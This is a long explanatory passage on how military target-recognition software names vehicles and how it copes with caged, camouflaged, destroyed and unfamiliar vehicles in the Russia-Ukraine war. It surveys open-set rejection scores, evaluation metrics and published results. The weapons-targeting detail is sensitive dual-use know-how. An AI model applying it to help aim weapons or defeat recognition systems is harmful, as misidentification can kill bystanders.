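# Recognizing modified, damaged and previously unseen vehicles in war

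## How a recognition system names a vehicle, and how war changes vehicles

Automatic target recognition is software that finds military objects in sensor images and assigns them a type. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper on a Lockheed Martin system, traces the field to efforts to spot enemy bombers in radar data during the Second World War. It later spread to optical, infrared and radar images from aircraft and satellites. Armed forces use it for reconnaissance, navigation and aiming weapons. Most current systems are neural networks. Developers adjust a network's internal numbers on large collections of labeled pictures until its labels match the ones provided, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like.

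Those pictures show vehicles as they looked at some earlier date. Since then, crews in the war between Russia and Ukraine have welded metal cages over turrets, hung nets and bolted on armor. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reported that by June 2026 they had also painted trucks in stripes, apparently to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. Many vehicles have been wrecked, and new types keep arriving. Whether software can still name such vehicles, and whether it gives any usable sign when it can't, depends on how it chooses a name.

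### From image to label

Suppose a drone films a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank that both armies operate. The video frame is 1,920 pixels wide, and the tank covers about 100 by 40 pixels. The software first shrinks the frame to the size that the network accepts. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), which tested ready-made models on military footage, used 640 by 640 pixels. At that scale the tank covers about 33 by 13 pixels, well inside the category that evaluators call "small" (an area under 32 by 32 pixels).

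The frame then goes through a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a score. Its layers turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that vary with edges, textures and shapes. Training determines which features count toward which label. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the features include colors, patterns, textures and gradients. Nobody specifies that a turret matters more than green paint, so if most tanks in the training pictures are green, the color can count toward the label "tank".

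The last layer computes one logit per class from the features of each box. A logit is a raw score for how well the box fits that class. Suppose the classes are T-72, T-80 and BMP-1 (a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle), and their logits are 5, 3 and 1. The softmax function converts these into numbers that sum to one, in this case 87%, 12% and just under 2%. The highest is the confidence score, which the software compares with a threshold that someone set beforehand. If the threshold is 50%, the label "T-72" goes to the operator's screen or the guidance software, but if it is 90%, no label is sent.

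Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A combine harvester with logits of 2, 0 and −2, a poor match for everything on the list, would also come out as a T-72 at 87%. Softmax divides the whole 100% among the trained classes, leaving nothing for "something else". This is closed-set recognition, which must always return one of the trained classes. Many current detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once, but they can still only return names on the list. Zero-shot recognition matches an image against text descriptions and needs no training images of the class, so names are easy to add, but it still needs a list. Open-set recognition adds the output "unknown", usually by setting a rejection threshold on some score, and the choice of score is itself a research subject.

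The steps can run in one network or in separate ones. YOLO detectors, six versions of which Liezenga and colleagues tested, produce boxes and class scores in a single pass. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organization TNO, instead cropped boxes out of video frames and gave the crops to a separate classifier. With a separate classifier, a bad box also makes the naming less reliable, because the classifier receives only what lies inside the box.

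### Detecting, recognizing, identifying

Detecting an object takes much less detail than naming it. Military engineers have divided the task into levels since 1958, when John Johnson of the US Army's laboratory at Fort Belvoir tested trained observers on nine targets viewed through image intensifiers. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) gives the definitions the Army later used. Detection separates an object of possible military interest from the background. Recognition determines its class, such as truck, personnel carrier or tank. Identification determines the member of the class, such as an M60 or an M48 tank.

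Johnson measured how much detail observers need to detect, recognize or identify a target. For each task, Johnson moved the target to the distance at which observers could only just perform it, put a pattern of bars at the same distance, and made the bars finer until observers could only just tell them apart. The measure is the number of these line pairs (one dark bar and one light) that fit across the target's smallest dimension, which for a vehicle is usually its height. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) gives averages of 1.0 line pair for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification.

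Johnson's averages can be converted into distances. The number of line pairs available on a target is *f* × *h* / *R*, where *f* is the finest pattern the sensor resolves, in line pairs per milliradian, *h* is the target's height in meters and *R* is the range in kilometers. For a sensor that resolves five line pairs per milliradian and a tank 2.2 meters high, the averages put detection at 11 kilometers, recognition at about 2.8 and identification at about 1.7, ignoring haze. A drone can therefore detect a tank long before the image is detailed enough to identify it as a T-72.

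The criteria are rough. In 1974 Johnson and Walter Lawson lowered the value for recognition to 3.0, added a level at 2.5 for telling tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, and stressed that all the values were averages for a 50% chance of success. Donohue faults the 1958 paper for omitting its raw data and not defining the clutter behind the targets. The values also describe human observers, and a neural network may not have the same limits. The order of difficulty should still carry over, because the distinguishing parts get smaller at each level. The outline is enough to tell a tank from a truck, but telling a T-72 from a T-64 or a T-80, which is fine-grained recognition, depends on details such as the size and spacing of the road wheels. A T-72B3, a modernized Russian version, differs from older T-72s mainly in its sights and armor blocks, which a cage or a net can easily hide.

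Systems also label vehicles at different levels of detail. Nearly all of the 18 classes in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) are types, such as T-62, T-72, T-90, BMP-1 and 2S1 (a self-propelled howitzer), and one is a general class for military trucks. Alblas and colleagues labeled their footage from Ukraine by function, for example "armored personnel carrier" or "self-propelled artillery". Liezenga and colleagues merged cars, vans and battle tanks into a single class, "vehicle", because they were testing models trained on civilian pictures. They note that a human would then have to judge the threat.

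### Training data, test data and mAP

Developers train a network on one set of labeled pictures and test it on another set that they keep out of training. The score holds for vehicles and scenes like those in the test data, which can be very similar to the training data. MSTAR, a collection of radar images long used in target recognition research, is an extreme case. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) uses a version with only one physical vehicle of each type. The T-72, serial number A64, appears in 299 training images taken at a radar angle of 17 degrees and 274 test images taken at 15 degrees.

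How a dataset is split into training and test images matters as much as its size. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) splits a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models either at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, or by location, with two simple scenes for training and three cluttered ones for testing. The split by location is closer to what a system faces in the field. The same gap between test data and field conditions exists in camera images. Alblas and colleagues compare a public set of mostly sharp photographs, centered on the vehicle, to 289 low-resolution crops from three videos of the war in Ukraine. They also note that any test set is a finite sample of an essentially unlimited range of possible images.

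Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They usually measure agreement by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box is correct if it has the right class and enough overlap, often 0.5 or more. A box that matches no object is a false alarm, as is a second box on the same tank. An object without a matching box is a miss.

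Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If the test images contain ten tanks and the detector returns eight boxes at a score threshold of 0.5, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. At a threshold of 0.3 it returns twelve boxes, eight of them correct, so precision drops to 67% and recall rises to 80%. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines average precision as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by going through all boxes from the highest score to the lowest. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

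A single mAP figure can make a detector look better or worse than it is. In the footage that Liezenga and colleagues used, the human-drawn boxes included the gun barrel, but the models' boxes sometimes left it out. A T-72 is about 9.5 meters long with the gun forward and 6.9 without it, so from the side a box around the hull alone has an overlap of roughly 0.73. Evaluators count that box as correct if the required overlap is 0.5, but at 0.75 they count it as a false alarm and the tank as a miss, although a gunner would say that the detector had found the tank. Stricter versions of mAP average over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, so they include this penalty.

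The figure can also overstate a detector's performance in use, because it summarizes results over the whole range of score thresholds, while a drone in flight uses one. *Zephyron* (2026), a design paper for a reconnaissance robot, makes this distinction and keeps results for each class separate, so that good results on a common class don't obscure failures on a rare one. The usual test sets contain labels only for classes on the list, so correctly returning "unknown" doesn't raise a detector's score.

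### Four kinds of change

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways a new image can differ from the training data, and call images of either kind out-of-distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines them with probabilities, where X is the image and Y the label. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the training pictures show dogs on grass, and the new picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes. The paper's example is a model trained only on cats and dogs that is shown a fox, which may well resemble a dog.

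For vehicles, the raincoat case is **appearance shift**, where a known type looks different. Examples are the T-72 under a cage, a truck in stripes and a howitzer under a net. A small alteration can be enough to hinder recognition. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tires laid on an aircraft's wings made it hard for many computer vision models to identify it as a plane.

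The fox case is a **new class**, a vehicle type absent from training, such as a newly delivered armored car or one that a workshop built from parts of several vehicles. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat novelty of class and change of appearance as separate axes, so an image can differ strongly from the training data in both. In their example of a driving system trained to recognize cars by day, a bicycle is a new class, and night is a change of appearance. In their model, some attributes determine an object's class and others can vary without changing it.

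This separation is less clear on a tank. Paint and mud vary freely, and the running gear helps identify the type, but a large enough metal shed hides the running gear. The separation also depends on the system's list of labels. A T-72B3 is a new class for a system that learned two older T-72 variants as separate classes, but not for a system whose only label is "tank".

Two wartime changes fall outside this scheme. One is a **changed state**. A burned-out T-72, or an intact one that its crew has abandoned, is still a T-72, so software that labels it a T-72 is correct by the rules of its test. But the tank is no longer a threat, and a drone that attacks it is wasted. The output cannot show that the tank is out of action unless the developers included labels such as "destroyed" or "abandoned".

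The other is **shared use**. Russia and Ukraine both field T-72s, along with many other Soviet-designed vehicles. A tank may look the same after it changes hands, and one army's tank may look the same as the other's. The image is then fully in-distribution, the vehicle label is right and the score can be high. Markings sometimes show which army has the tank, but without them or some other clue in the image, no method that works from the image alone can tell.

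### The caged T-72

A T-72 fitted with a cage is still a T-72, so software that was not trained on caged vehicles makes a classification error if it returns "unknown". An operator about to release a weapon may still want "unknown" as a warning that the software has less evidence than usual for naming the vehicle.

Researchers disagree about when an altered example of a known class counts as known, and *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) sets out the two definitions in use. New-class detection treats every such example as known, on the view that a good model should handle changes such as raincoats and cages. Failure detection treats it as known only if the model labels it correctly. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts the failure-detection rule, accepting correctly classified objects of known classes and abstaining on everything else. The two rules apply to vehicles as follows.

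| Object in the image | Label from the software | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified T-72 | T-72 | accept | accept |
| Caged T-72 | T-72 | accept | accept |
| Caged T-72 | truck | accept | reject |
| Tank of an untrained type | T-72 | reject | reject |
| Burned-out T-72 | T-72 | accept | accept |
| T-72 of one's own army | T-72 | accept | accept |

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), whose test images are medical and industrial, argues for a stricter rule. If a change hides or distorts the visual cues needed for a decision, the software should reject the image even when the label is right, because a label that is right by luck is no reason for trust. This rule would not change the result for a tank with a light cage over its turret roof, but it would change the "accept" in the second row to "reject" for a tank inside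 a shed of sheet metal. It seems the better rule for weapons, though it is harder to test because somebody has to decide how much of a tank must be visible for "T-72" to be more than a guess.

Whichever rule an army adopts, its system can make two serious errors. It can accept a vehicle it should reject, such as the combine harvester labeled as a tank or, in De Cubber's example, a school bus that matches what the software learned from military buses. It can also reject a vehicle it should recognize, such as a working tank whose crew has welded a frame on top. False alarms and misses are broader categories, because false alarms also include boxes drawn on bushes and misses also include tanks that never got a box.

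Raising the rejection threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections, and lowering it does the reverse. How much harm each error does depends on the job. An analyst sorting thousands of images can look again at whatever comes back as "unknown", so wrong rejections mostly waste time. On a munition with no link to an operator, a wrong acceptance may kill bystanders. Both errors would be easier to avoid if altered tanks and unfamiliar vehicles produced different scores, but *TrustLoRA* warns that a change in appearance tends to blur that difference. Any threshold strict enough to reject the unfamiliar vehicles will then also reject some of the caged T-72s.

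## Confidence scores and methods for rejecting unknown objects

A rejection method computes a score for each object and compares it with the rejection threshold. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, write the rule as

G = k\* if γ ≥ θ, otherwise "unknown",

where k\* is the predicted class, γ the score and θ the threshold. Most methods change only γ. They can withhold a wrong name, but they can't replace it with the right one.

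The choice of γ determines which vehicles' labels look trustworthy. Suppose a classifier with three classes (tank, truck and infantry fighting vehicle) receives images of an ordinary tank, a tank under a cage and a vehicle of a type absent from training. In the invented logits below, "tank" always has the highest value, so all three vehicles get that label.

| Vehicle | Logits | Highest softmax value | Highest logit | Energy score |
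|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tank | 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 6 | 6.02 |
| Caged tank | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 3 | 3.17 |
| Unknown vehicle | 4, −1, −2 | 0.991 | 4 | 4.01 |

### Softmax, highest logit and energy

The softmax value of class *k* is exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k* and the sum runs over all classes. The usual confidence score is the largest of these values. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this score in 2017 as a baseline for spotting unfamiliar images, and researchers still compare new methods with it.

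The highest-logit score is max *z*ₖ. The energy score is log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), the natural logarithm of the summed exponentials. For the caged tank, the exponentials of 3, 1 and 0 are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Their sum is 23.8, which gives an energy score of 3.17. A high score here means a familiar object, but many papers put a minus sign in front of the energy score, which reverses its meaning.

The logarithm of the highest softmax value equals the highest logit minus the energy score. For the unknown vehicle, this is 4 − 4.009 = −0.009, so the highest softmax value is exp(−0.009) = 0.991. Adding 10 to every logit raises the energy score by 10 but leaves softmax unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score exceeds the highest logit by at most log *K*, where *K* is the number of classes, or about 1.1 for three classes.

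In the example, no threshold on softmax, energy or the highest logit accepts both tanks and rejects the unknown vehicle. Softmax gives its highest value to the unknown vehicle, so any threshold that rejects it (above 0.991) also rejects both tanks. The energy score is much higher for the ordinary tank than for the unknown vehicle, but a threshold of 4.5 rejects both the caged tank and the unknown vehicle, and a threshold of 3 accepts both. The highest logit ranks the vehicles in the same order as energy.

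The case for logits is stronger when the list of classes is long. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed the highest logit as a baseline because the number of classes doesn't affect unnormalized logits. Suppose a blurred T-72 gets logits of 6, 5.8 and 5.7 for T-72, T-64 and T-80. Its highest softmax value is only 0.39 because three similar classes share the total, although the object plainly belongs among the known classes. The highest logit is still 6.

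### Why softmax can be near 1 for an unfamiliar vehicle

The last layer of a network compares the object's features, a list of numbers φ, with a list of weights *w* for each class. Leaving out constant offsets, the logit of class *c* is

*z*_c = ‖*w*_c‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos α_c,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow and α_c is the angle between the two arrows. If φ keeps its direction and doubles in length, every logit doubles. The unknown vehicle's logits would go from (4, −1, −2) to (8, −2, −4) and its softmax value from 0.991 to 0.99995. At half the length the value would be 0.88. The direction of the features determines the label, and their length has a large effect on the confidence.

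van den Bergh and colleagues work out how large a lead guarantees high confidence. If the best logit leads the runner-up by Δ, each of the other *K* − 1 classes contributes at most exp(−Δ) as much as the winner. The highest softmax value is then at least 1 / (1 + (*K* − 1) exp(−Δ)). It exceeds 1 − ε whenever

Δ > log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(*K* − 1).

With three classes, a lead of 4.6 + 0.7 = 5.3 over the second-highest logit guarantees 99% confidence. A smaller lead can be enough if the third logit is further behind, which is why the unknown vehicle reaches 0.991 with a lead of 5.

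Training routinely produces leads this large. The standard loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so training pushes toward large leads on the training images. Developers usually also penalize large weights, so the model achieves these leads mainly through longer feature vectors. Nothing in the loss concerns vehicles outside the list. A new tracked vehicle with a turret may have many of the features that count toward "tank" and hardly any that count toward "truck", which gives "tank" a large lead. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in general, when unknown objects overlap with a known class in the feature space, the model gives them unjustifiably high confidence.

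Open-set researchers express this weakness as open-space risk, which Walter Scheirer and colleagues introduced in 2013. Open space is the part of the feature space far from any training example. The risk is the share of the region labeled "known" that lies there:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the model accepts an object as known and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space and S is the whole space under consideration. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting training goal as minimizing R_O plus a weighted term for errors on the training data. A softmax classifier does badly by this standard because the region it labels "tank" with 99% confidence extends without limit in the tank direction. An energy threshold rejects the region near the origin, where all logits are small, but still accepts everything beyond the training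 tanks.

In practice the energy score still helps, because unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper treats new classes and changed appearance separately, observed this in both general photographs and images of bird species. They think this is why the highest-logit and energy scores did best in their small-scale tests. But the energy score will not reject an unknown vehicle that produces a long feature vector.

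### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers usually compare scores across all thresholds. For each threshold, they plot the share of known objects accepted against the share of unknown objects accepted. AUROC is the area under the resulting curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 100% is perfect separation and 50% is chance. In the example, counting both tanks as known gives two known-unknown pairs. Softmax ranks both pairs wrongly, for an AUROC of 0%. Energy ranks the ordinary tank correctly and the caged tank wrongly, for an AUROC of 50%.

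FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known objects pass. If a test has 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown vehicles and 400 of the unknowns pass, FPR95 is 40%. The accepted vehicles then include 950 known and 400 unknown, so about 30% are unknown. With only 100 unknowns in the test, FPR95 would still be 40%, but unknowns would make up about 4% of the accepted vehicles. FPR95 does not take into account how common unknown vehicles are in the field.

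FPR95 can also mean a different quantity. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) counts unknowns as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of known objects that the system wrongly rejects when it rejects 95% of the unknowns. Both quantities measure overlap between the scores of known and unknown objects, but the numbers are not interchangeable.

### Distance to the training data

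Distance scores address open-space risk directly, because they fall off in every direction away from the training examples. The Mahalanobis score uses the average feature list μ_c of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary within classes. The distance to class *c* is

d_c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c),

and the smallest d_c is the score, with large values meaning unfamiliar. Dividing by the variation means that a deviation counts for less where training images already differ a lot. If the training tanks come in many colors, another color adds little distance. The nearest-neighbor score skips the averages and takes the mean distance to the *k* closest training images. Bhatti and colleagues used *k* = 5.

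A distance score can work where an energy score fails. If the three logits in the example serve as features and the training tanks cluster around (6, 2, 1), the caged tank lies 3.3 away and the unknown vehicle 4.7 away, so a limit of 4 sorts all three vehicles correctly. This result depends on the invented numbers, and a larger cage could easily move the tank further away than 4.7.

Whether distance scores work on real images depends heavily on the network that produces the features. Bhatti and colleagues trained a last layer on six classes of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and used the other four classes as unknowns. With features from ResNet-50, an older type of image network, AUROC was 60.1% for softmax, 64.6% for energy, 52.6% for nearest neighbor and 48.1% for Mahalanobis, slightly worse than chance. With CLIP, a network trained to match web images with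 their captions, AUROC ranged only from 84.5% for softmax to 88.0% for nearest neighbor. The choice of network affected AUROC far more than the choice of score. Even with CLIP and energy, rejecting 95% of the unknowns also rejected 37.6% of the known objects.

The CLIP figures probably overstate how well the method handles new vehicles. CLIP's web images very likely included the frogs, horses, ships and trucks that served as unknowns, so these classes were new only to the last layer, whereas a vehicle that a workshop built last month is new to every layer. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in their tests on car and aircraft models by not pretraining on ImageNet, a large general photo collection that includes overlapping classes.

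### OpenMax and class-specific thresholds

OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, was the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition. It converts distance into an extra "unknown" output. Kareinen and colleagues, who tested it on microscope images of plankton, describe the steps:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.
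2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution (a curve for modeling extreme values) to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, find its distance *d* from the average of each of the α highest-scoring classes, and multiply that class's logit by ω = 1 − ((α − *i*)/α) · F(*d*). Here *i* is the class's rank, and F(*d*) is the fitted probability that a member of the class would lie closer than *d*.
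4. Add up what the multiplication removed, use the sum as the logit of "unknown", and apply softmax to all the classes including the new one.

Suppose the unknown vehicle lies so far from the tank average that ω for "tank" is 0.3, and the other logits don't change. The tank logit drops from 4 to 1.2, and the 2.8 removed from it becomes the logit for "unknown". Softmax over 2.8, 1.2, −1 and −2 gives "unknown" a probability of 81%. The method also rejects an image if the highest probability falls below a threshold.

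Recognizing plankton is similar to recognizing armored vehicles, because species can differ in small details and the instruments also capture particles and species that the model wasn't trained on. Kareinen and colleagues compared one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, set at a chosen quantile of that class's scores. Separate thresholds raised accuracy on average, although a well-chosen single threshold also gave high accuracy. The quantile method needs no examples of unknown objects, but it keeps the share of known objects rejected near the chosen level only if those objects look like the images used to set the thresholds. If none of those images shows a tank with a cage, a threshold meant to reject 5% of tanks can reject far more of the caged ones.

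### Classifiers trained to reject

Another approach is to train the system to reject objects. A one-vs-all system has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. Each classifier converts its logit *z* into a value between 0 and 1, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), and the system labels an object "unknown" if every classifier rejects it.

This design can reject a known object as unknown when it is photographed under new conditions, a weakness that matters for caged tanks. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to an imbalance in the training examples. The positive examples for "tank" come from a single class, while the negative examples come from all the others and vary much more. Training therefore places the boundary close to the positive examples, and a known object in new conditions can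 fall outside it. The paper's remedy is to train on images from several settings and favor changes to the network that reduce the error across settings and classes together. This improved results on the paper's benchmarks, but it requires images from several settings.

Developers can also add a single "unknown" class and train it on pictures of objects outside the known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared this design with methods that instead train the network to give those pictures short feature vectors. On small test sets, every method that used the extra pictures beat those that didn't, by up to 5.9 percentage points on a measure that combines correctly naming known objects with rejecting unknown ones. On the hardest ImageNet test, where the extra pictures resembled the known classes, the methods that shorten feature vectors mostly did worse than plain softmax.

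The cause is an effect called magnitude collapse. If the extra pictures look like a known class, shortening their features also shortens those of the known class. In a test with handwritten digits, the extra characters resembled 1 and 9. With the methods that shorten features, the share of 1s that the system accepted and named correctly fell to between 58.1% and 88.7%, while it stayed above 96.7% for the digits without look-alikes. A separate "unknown" class avoids the collapse because its training pictures need long features to reach a probability near 1. Combining this class with PostMax, a recent score that uses both features and logits, gave the largest gain on the hardest test, 8.3 points.

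Using pictures of foreign tanks as training examples of "unknown" could damage recognition of the T-72 if the training method shortens their feature vectors. Pictures of buses and tractors would do little harm. The digit test also shows why a good result on a small benchmark is weak evidence of how well a method will work on a list of similar military types.

Zhao and colleagues add random noise to a trained network's weights several times, without retraining it, and measure how much the output changes. They then train two further classifiers to separate known from unknown objects. Their framework outperformed existing methods on most measures, but the tests used the industrial datasets SCADA, GAS and ELECTRA, not vehicle images. The framework also trains the added classifiers on incoming objects it has already flagged as unknown. An analyst with a large archive could do that, but a munition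 in flight would have no such collection.

### Accuracy on known classes

Much of the apparent progress in rejecting unknown objects has come from better ordinary classifiers. Vaze and colleagues trained three methods on the standard small benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for rejecting unknown ones. They then improved only the training of the plain softmax baseline, using longer runs, more varied image alterations and softened labels. This raised its AUROC on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, from the 57.7% reported in earlier papers to 82.7%. Scoring by the highest logit instead of the highest softmax probability added 0.3 points. The improved baseline matched a much more elaborate method given the same training.

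They explain this by calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model with lower test error should be better calibrated, so its low-confidence answers should be a better sign of something new. The relation was weaker on ImageNet, where the correlation across different types of network was 0.88 for unknowns that resembled the known classes and 0.63 for those that didn't. Within one family of networks, the correlation was 0.99 or higher.

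Wang and colleagues later found the same positive relation between accuracy and rejection on small datasets, but an inverse one on large datasets. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) tested models trained on bird species. One named the known species correctly 88.3% of the time and another 78.2%. The less accurate model was better at detecting dissimilar unknown species (AUROC of 88.5% against 86.2%) but worse at detecting similar ones (75.4% against 78.0%). An army that improves its classifier will probably improve rejection as well, but it can't judge rejection from accuracy alone.

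No single score has performed best in every test. Bahavan and colleagues paired each training method with four scores and found that the highest logit was usually the best or second-best score. On car models, though, nearest neighbor was the best score for one training method (AUROC 92.1% on dissimilar unknowns) and the worst for another (72.8%). Van den Bergh and colleagues found that scores that use the length of the feature vectors did best at large scale, as long as training had not shortened the vectors.

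### Unknown vehicles that resemble known ones

Rejection is much harder when an unknown object resembles a known class. To test this, Vaze and colleagues sorted unseen birds, cars and aircraft into easy and hard groups by the number of visible attributes they share with the training classes. Using the highest logit as the confidence score, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.0% for the easy group of unseen car models and 82.2% for the hard one. Vaze and colleagues got 90.7% and 82.3% on aircraft models. Bahavan and colleagues designed their training method specifically for this problem and reached 94.1% and 83.1% on cars, so most of the gap remains.

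A new type of armored vehicle is usually hard to reject as unknown because it resembles the vehicles in the training set. It has armor plate, tracks or large wheels, the same drab paint, and often a turret. A combine harvester shares fewer of these features and should be easier to reject.

Changes in appearance complicate this further because they also affect the scores of known objects. In tests by Wang and colleagues on a network trained on ImageNet, the highest logit separated ordinary test photographs from artistic renditions of the same classes with an AUROC of 86.7%. It separated the same photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of 80.3% for the easy group and 75.1% for the hard group. Known objects in an unusual form therefore often scored lower than objects of new classes, just as the caged tank scores below the unknown vehicle in the example.

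In the same comparison, the two logit-based scores, highest logit and energy, improved on softmax only in flagging known classes that looked different. Averaged over the tests with new classes, all three scores had an AUROC of 80.7%. On the tests with changed appearance, softmax had 75.5%, the highest logit 77.9% and energy 78.1%. The improvement is useful to someone who wants a warning about any unusual image, but it doesn't help separate a caged T-72 from a new type.

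### Vehicles that never get a box

The methods described so far assume that there is an object to score, but a detector scores only what it has drawn a box around. Developers train detectors to find the listed classes and ignore everything else as background, so a detector may give a new vehicle a box with the wrong name, which its score might reveal, or no box at all. Without a box there are no logits, so no score threshold can label the vehicle "unknown".

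Training data can cause a detector to miss unknown objects. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) distinguishes classes that never appeared in training from classes that appeared without a label. A detector learns to treat the unlabeled ones as background. For example, if the training footage showed quad bikes beside tanks and only the tanks were labeled, the detector will have learned to ignore quad bikes.

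The usual measures, AUROC and FPR95, leave out such misses. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) examined the standard benchmark, in which a detector trained on one image collection runs on images from others. In the worst case the detector drew no box in 59% of the images, so researchers had computed both measures from the remaining 41%. A method could therefore have an excellent AUROC even if the detector missed most unknown objects. The paper adds measures of how many unknown objects a detector finds and how many it labels as a known class.

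They also compared unknown objects that resembled the known classes with those that did not. Detectors found the similar objects more easily but more often confused them with known classes. By that pattern, a detector would usually draw a box around a new tank and mislabel it, but would more often miss an unfamiliar small ground robot.

In *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) ran a test on civilian vehicles that is close to the military case. They divided 24 vehicle classes into four groups, trained detectors on one group at a time and tested whether they marked the rest as unknown. A standard detector with a simple rule comparing the two highest class scores had an average precision of 39.8 on known vehicles and 15.9 on unknown ones. Three specialized open-set methods scored 0.3, 6.9 and 14.4 on the unknown vehicles. The weak result for vehicles does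 not hold for all objects, since the standard detector did nearly as well on unknown animal classes as on known ones (34.2 against 36.8). The researchers had removed the labels of unknown vehicles from the training images, and they note that the detectors may have learned to treat those vehicles as background.

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold recovers some missed objects, but it also puts boxes around background. In *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), the gap in confidence scores between known objects and background was 0.530, but between unknown objects and background it was only 0.126. The paper proposes a separate objectness score, which estimates how likely a region is to contain any object and widens the gap for unknown objects to 0.538. This score can be used to detect a new vehicle, but a second score is then needed to determine whether the vehicle is known.

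That second decision is difficult in a detector partly because confidence depends on the size and position of the box. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) points out this dependence, which means a fixed threshold may treat the same tank differently at two distances. The paper also reports that the advantage of VOS, a well-known method that trains on artificial unknowns, largely disappears when known and unknown objects come from the same image collection. Part of its earlier success may have come from differences between collections. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) describes three ways a newer open-set detector still fails. When the evidence in a region wrongly favors a known class, the detector suppresses the "unknown" answer and keeps the wrong name. When the evidence is weak, it can suppress too much and miss the object. In crowded scenes, it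 may merge boxes from neighboring objects and apply one wrong decision to all of them, which could easily happen with vehicles parked close together under trees.

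## Measured performance on unknown vehicles and on footage from Ukraine

Researchers have tested most rejection methods on photographs of animals, cars and aircraft. Fewer tests use military vehicles, and most of the public ones draw on two American sources. One is a set of infrared and visible images that the US Army released for developing recognition software, distributed by the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC). The other is the radar collection MSTAR. Researchers usually leave some vehicle types out of training, include them in the test, and measure how well a score separates them from the types used in training.

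### Infrared and visible cameras

*An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (Scherreik and Rigling, 2015) describes an early test on pictures from a forward-looking infrared camera, which records heat. The test grouped vehicles into three classes (wheeled, armored personnel carrier and tank) and left one or more classes out of training. The classifiers were support vector machines, an older technique that separates classes with boundaries in the feature space. One version rejected objects as unknown if they fell beyond a second boundary, and another rejected those whose class probability fell below a threshold. With classes this broad, an unknown vehicle might be a tank shown to software trained only on trucks and personnel carriers. A new model of tank differs much less from the tanks that software has already been trained on.

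In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022), Safaei, VS and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory used narrower classes. They took eight types from the DSIAC images: a pickup, a sport utility vehicle and six Soviet-designed military vehicles, including the T-72 and the BMP-2. They randomly chose five types as known and three as unknown, and repeated the experiment with different random choices. They cropped each vehicle out of its image using the box supplied in the dataset, so the software did not have to find the vehicles.

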